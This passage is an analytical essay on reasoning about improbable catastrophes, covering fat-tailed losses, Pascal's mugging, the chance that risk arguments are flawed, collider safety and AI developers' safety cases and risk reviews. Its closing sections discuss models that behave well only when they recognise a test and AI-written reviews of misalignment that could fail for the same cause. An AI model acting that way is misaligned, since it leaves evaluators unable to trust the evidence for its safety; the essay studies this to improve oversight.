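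Nordhaus also worked out when the expected loss stays finite. Let c be consumption and a be risk aversion, with a above 1. Utility is c^(1−a)/(1−a), which falls towards minus infinity as c approaches zero. Let the probability density near zero be proportional to c^k, so that a larger k means a thinner tail. (Weitzman used k for something else, the strength of prior knowledge.) Multiplying utility by probability gives a term proportional to c^(k+1−a), and its sum all the way down to zero is finite only if

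k + 2 > a

| Effect of each tenfold fall in consumption | a = 2.5, k = 1.5 | a = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of utility grows by a factor of | 32 | 316 |
| Chance of falling that low shrinks by a factor of | 316 | 100 |
| Contribution to the expected loss | shrinks to a tenth | grows 3.2 times |
| Expected utility | finite | infinite |

A fat tail is therefore not enough to make the expected loss infinite, because the result also depends on risk aversion. Nordhaus says that in the first case expected marginal utility, the quantity Weitzman used, is finite too. But his stricter condition for it to be finite is k + 1 > a. Both sides equal 2.5, so the condition narrowly fails and expected marginal utility is infinite. Weitzman's infinite result doesn't depend on such a narrow margin, because he gave the logarithm of consumption a fat tail, which leaves much more probability near zero consumption.

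To see which case is realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a tail exponent of about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and 2.4 for those of more than 70%. He concluded that an infinite expected loss would require more risk aversion than people normally show. But a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, so these data are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse. Nordhaus also argued, independently of these data, that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however bad they are. He still thought extreme events, such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement", deserved careful attention.

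### Whether a cap solves it

Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman, who capped the loss in his own model, had already argued that this only moves the problem to the choice of cap. He thought it equally arbitrary to treat a small, imprecise probability as zero.

His model shows when that choice matters. With the risk aversion of 2 that he used, the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate a catastrophic risk is pV/(1 + pV), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and V is the value of survival as a multiple of consumption per head.

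| Probability of catastrophe | Share worth giving up if V = 100 | Share worth giving up if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10^(−20) | effectively nothing | effectively nothing |

At 0.5%, the choice of cap greatly changes the answer, as Weitzman said. At 10^(−20), the whole world should pay about a tenth of a cent even with the higher cap, so Nordhaus's $10 trillion problem disappears. It returns only if V is around 10^19. Someone could reach that figure by counting everyone who might ever live, if they estimate a large enough future population. A cap therefore prevents Pascal's mugging only if people are willing to keep it well below such values.

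### Whether precaution forbids everything

Another common complaint is that a rule against any chance of ruin would forbid everything, since nothing is perfectly safe. Weitzman himself asked whether precaution would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule covers only harm that spreads. It doesn't forbid crossing a road, because people look before they cross and one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They also reject the suggestion that precaution means acting as if the Loch Ness monster existed, since even a real monster could harm only people at the lake.

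This deals with everyday risks but not with a mugger who threatens to destroy the world. Because Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, any probability above zero that the threat is real would justify giving in. In practice, they can reject the threat by asking for a scientific account of how the harm would spread, like the one they give for genetically modified crops. A mugger who claims magic powers can't provide one. An AI system that copies itself across computer networks comes closer to meeting this requirement, though critics would dispute that it could go on to cause extinction.

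The rule also gives no clear answer when both options carry a risk of ruin. If giving up advanced AI made humanity less able to stop a deadly pandemic, then building it and giving it up would both risk an infinite loss. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the source of a danger to adding a new technology to fight it. That preference is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show which risk is greater.

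### Paying attention to improbable disasters

A more modest case for caution needs no infinities. The philosopher Price (2023) makes it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. NASA failed to follow it in 1986, when it launched the shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings about its seals. Managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

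Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. It isn't clear what would count as a flight for AI, and this matters because a limit of one in 10 million per year is much looser than one in 10 million for the whole future of AI.

Price's principle is mainly about which dangers deserve attention, and giving a danger attention requires little sacrifice. When scientists realised that asteroids could threaten humanity, governments funded surveys of the sky rather than taking drastic precautions, and the surveys showed that the risk was small. Pascal's mugger, by contrast, demands money immediately and offers nothing to investigate. But the principle sets no minimum probability, so a large enough threat would deserve attention however unlikely it was. The principle supports research and monitoring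 better than it supports burdensome restrictions, because justifying those requires some idea of how likely the harm is.

### When the odds are not tiny

The mugging objection assumes that the probability is tiny, and many people who worry about AI think it is not. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was much lower, but still far above 10^(−20).

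If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, calling it a "tail risk" understates it. An airline would ground a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing without needing a theory of fat tails. The mugging objection also fails at 10%, because the argument no longer depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. But people who give such an estimate have to defend it directly, and problems with reference classes and track records make forecasts of extinction unreliable.

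A weaker version of the objection is that one person can do little to change the risk. Even if the total risk is 10%, one researcher's career might reduce it by only a millionth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would still save 80 lives on average. A seat belt is also very unlikely to save someone on a single trip, yet seat belts save many lives because millions of people wear them. Work on AI safety is similar if many small contributions together reduce the risk, but that claim again needs evidence.

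Some people defend a 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe until someone challenges it, then say that even one chance in a million would justify the same measures. This replaces an argument that depends on evidence about AI with one that depends almost entirely on how much value one places on what would be lost. The Pascal's mugging objection is a good answer to the second argument if the people making that argument keep raising the value until any measure seems justified.

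## The chance that a risk estimate is itself wrong: Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg

When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is usually far greater. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out what this implies for asteroids, pandemics and, above all, particle colliders.

### The formula

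Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that rule to both terms gives

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

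where P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. An expert's report provides only that one number. Even a proof that a catastrophe is impossible shows only that P(X|A) is zero.

In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000. The total is

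10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6)

or just over one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion stroke of bad luck.

In his dismal theorem, Weitzman also averages over what an analyst doesn't know, but only over the possible spreads of a probability distribution within one model, while Ord and colleagues average over the possibilities that the model is right or wrong.

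### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is general, like Newton's laws of motion. The model applies it to a case, such as one asteroid's path past the Earth, and the calculation produces the number. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

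P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C)

Each part has failed in practice. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because it left out radioactivity, then unknown, which generates heat inside the Earth. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

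Separating the theory, the model and the calculation shows where checking would help. Suppose the theory is 99.99% likely to be adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%. The argument is then about 98.9% likely to be sound, and redoing the arithmetic would hardly raise that figure, because most of the doubt is about the model.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate a general error rate for scientific papers. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the error rate, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But the estimate includes retractions for misconduct as well as honest error, and biomedical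 papers may be a poor guide to physics or AI.

The error rate also depends on what counts as a flaw. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. If every such slip counts as a flaw, P(not A) is high, but P(X|not A) is barely above the original estimate because most slips don't affect the conclusion. If only errors that undermine the conclusion count, P(not A) is lower and P(X|not A) is higher. Combining an error rate that includes trivial slips with the P(X|not A) for serious errors overstates the risk.

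### Two colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists asked whether it could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the planet into the same kind of matter. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues studied the question in 1999 using cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe. They estimated how many strangelets these collisions would create and how many would end up inside stars. They compared the result with how often stars explode and concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

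Their argument takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the risk estimate. Because 0.3% is the chance of a mistake rather than of a disaster, it adds more than 2 in a billion to the risk only if the annual chance of disaster, given a mistake, is above about 7 in 10 million. Few people could rule that out without another argument.

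Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after RHIC had been running for five years. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to its inhabitants even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed the flaw, but correcting it did not raise the estimate. An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, though a single case can't show that flaws are usually harmless.

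The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was that it might create black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built their 2008 safety analysis in layers. They argued that any such black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

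Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer guards against the failure of the one before. However, the layers rely on some of the same physics, so they are not fully independent.

Ord and colleagues then ask how good the LHC argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X) can be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Suppose the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Then

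P(X|not A) ≤ (1.5 × 10^(−7)) / 10^(−4) = 0.15%

They offer these numbers as an illustration, and say that a figure below 0.15% would need a substantive argument. They conclude that the safety report should not be the final word, which is a more modest claim than saying the LHC was dangerous. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived a one-in-a-million risk too.

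Some physicists were much more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano cited a probability of disaster below 10^(−40) at an Oxford conference. But if the argument had a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total would still be 10^(−24), which is 10 million billion times larger. A theory can imply a figure like 10^(−40), but nobody can be that sure of having applied the right theory correctly.

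### Objections and replies

Doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk whenever a catastrophe would be more likely if the argument were unsound. This is because the probability of the catastrophe, P(X), is a weighted average of its probability if the argument is sound, P(X|A), and its probability if the argument is unsound, P(X|not A). When the argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt lowers the estimate when an argument gives a probability close to 1.

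Another complaint is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This is a better answer to Pascal's mugging than treating ruin as an infinite loss, since it compares both options. It still relies on judging which mechanisms are plausible, which is what people dispute about colliders and AI.

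The method also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself, which could contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported probabilities at face value. The probability in their example then becomes 0.9 × 10^(−9) + 0.1 × 10^(−6), or about one in 10 million. That is a tenth of their own figure but still 100 times the report's.

### The number nobody knows

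The weakest point is P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument against it is unsound. Its value in the paper's main example is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what it should be for the LHC. If the example's other values stay the same, the result depends almost entirely on this one.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
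|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking the activity safe but leaves any other reasons in place, so it doesn't show that the activity is dangerous. P(X|not A) therefore depends on how risky the activity would seem if nobody had made the argument. Dropping a pencil would seem hardly risky at all, but reasonable people could give estimates that differ by a factor of a million for a machine that creates conditions nobody has studied.

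The kind of flaw can matter too. A mistake in arithmetic doesn't change the background view, but a failure of theory, like Kelvin's, means the world contains something the experts didn't know about. That could make the activity safer or more dangerous.

Price defends using such rough probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice, because there is nothing better to work with. That justifies making a guess but doesn't make the guess accurate. The formula is more useful for testing someone else's confidence. Anyone who says that a total risk is below one in a million must also defend the claim that P(not A) multiplied by P(X|not A) is below one in a million. A critic can ask for that defence without knowing either probability.

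### From colliders to AI

Ord and colleagues didn't discuss AI in the paper, so applying the formula to AI extends their work. The formula doesn't require a fat tail, because X can be a single yes-or-no event such as extinction. It also doesn't require X to have happened before. Even when a catastrophe has no precedent, the argument behind a risk estimate can be compared with many past expert arguments, which provides some evidence for estimating P(not A). This comparison doesn't help estimate P(X|not A), so the old disagreement about AI applies fully to that term.

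Imagine a developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at one in a million. A reviewer gives the developer's argument a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and thinks that the risk would be 1% if it had one. The total is

0.95 × 10^(−6) + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure. More testing of the kind the argument already relies on might reduce its own estimate to one in 10 million, but the total would fall by less than 1%. Halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total. The developer should therefore spend its next month having outsiders attack the argument.

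If the developer's own estimate were 10%, the same reviewer's doubts would lower it only to about 9.6%. The formula usually makes little difference to estimates that high, but it can make a large one if the argument is as likely to be wrong as right. In that case, an estimate of 10% could become anything from 5% to 55%, depending on P(X|not A).

The formula lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose somebody argues that superhuman AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. If the reader would put the risk at 1% without the argument, the total is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. That would still be an emergency, but the chance of survival has risen from 1% to about 30%. Readers who use the chance of a flawed argument to criticize confident reassurance have to apply it to confident predictions of doom as well.

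### Safety cases and risk reports

Developers now make the kind of argument that the formula is about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

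Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure how much confidence such an argument deserves. They examined a small part of a case that a model could not help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. For 99.99% confidence, by the same arithmetic, each component could have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of being wrong. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach even 99.3% where a component involves predicting the future. They added that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one chain. Ord and colleagues liked the LHC analysis for the same reason.

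They distinguish the probability stated in a safety claim from the confidence its argument deserves, and treat belief in a system's safety as depending on both. The formula of Ord and colleagues is one way to combine them, but it also requires P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. A developer that is 95% confident in its safety case and wants the total risk below one in a million needs that risk to be below 1 in 50,000.

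A conclusion about risk can be more credible than the argument given for it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which is an error of calculation. It also found that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it, which is closer to an error in the argument's model. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that Claude could not do such work. In the formula's terms, A was false but P(X|not A) was still very low.

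METR reached a similar conclusion about misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and by August 2026 the company was calling it low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

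This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a flawed argument about its goals does little harm. Once the model is capable enough, P(X|not A) rises even if the argument is no worse. A safety case that was good enough in July 2026 could therefore be inadequate for a later model even if it contains no new mistakes.

Argument error is also more dangerous for AI than for colliders, because a model, unlike a strangelet, may be able to tell when it is being tested. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would make the evidence for its safety unreliable and would also be more likely to cause harm. The flaw in the argument and the catastrophe would then have a common cause, so P(X|not A) could be higher than the risk that seemed reasonable before anyone made the argument. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its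 limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

How much this changes the estimate depends on what "low" means. If it means 1 in 100, the imaginary reviewer's doubts make no difference, but if it means one in a million, they account for nearly the whole risk. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and asks for much more of the underlying evidence. With a stated number, readers could at least tell how strong the supporting argument has to be.

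Ord and colleagues recommend testing an argument's predictions about smaller accidents, having other people repeat the work, and having a "red" team argue for danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. They think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Testing predictions about smaller accidents is difficult for AI because those accidents may come from a different process than a catastrophe. Independent checking is more promising, but Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

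Developers can also lose some of the benefit of checking by using AI to do it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent when no person understands the argument. In its August report, Anthropic includes a review of its misalignment assessment, written by its own model, Claude. Such a review may catch mistakes in arithmetic or logic, but if Claude is misaligned, the review could fail in the same situation as the argument it checks.
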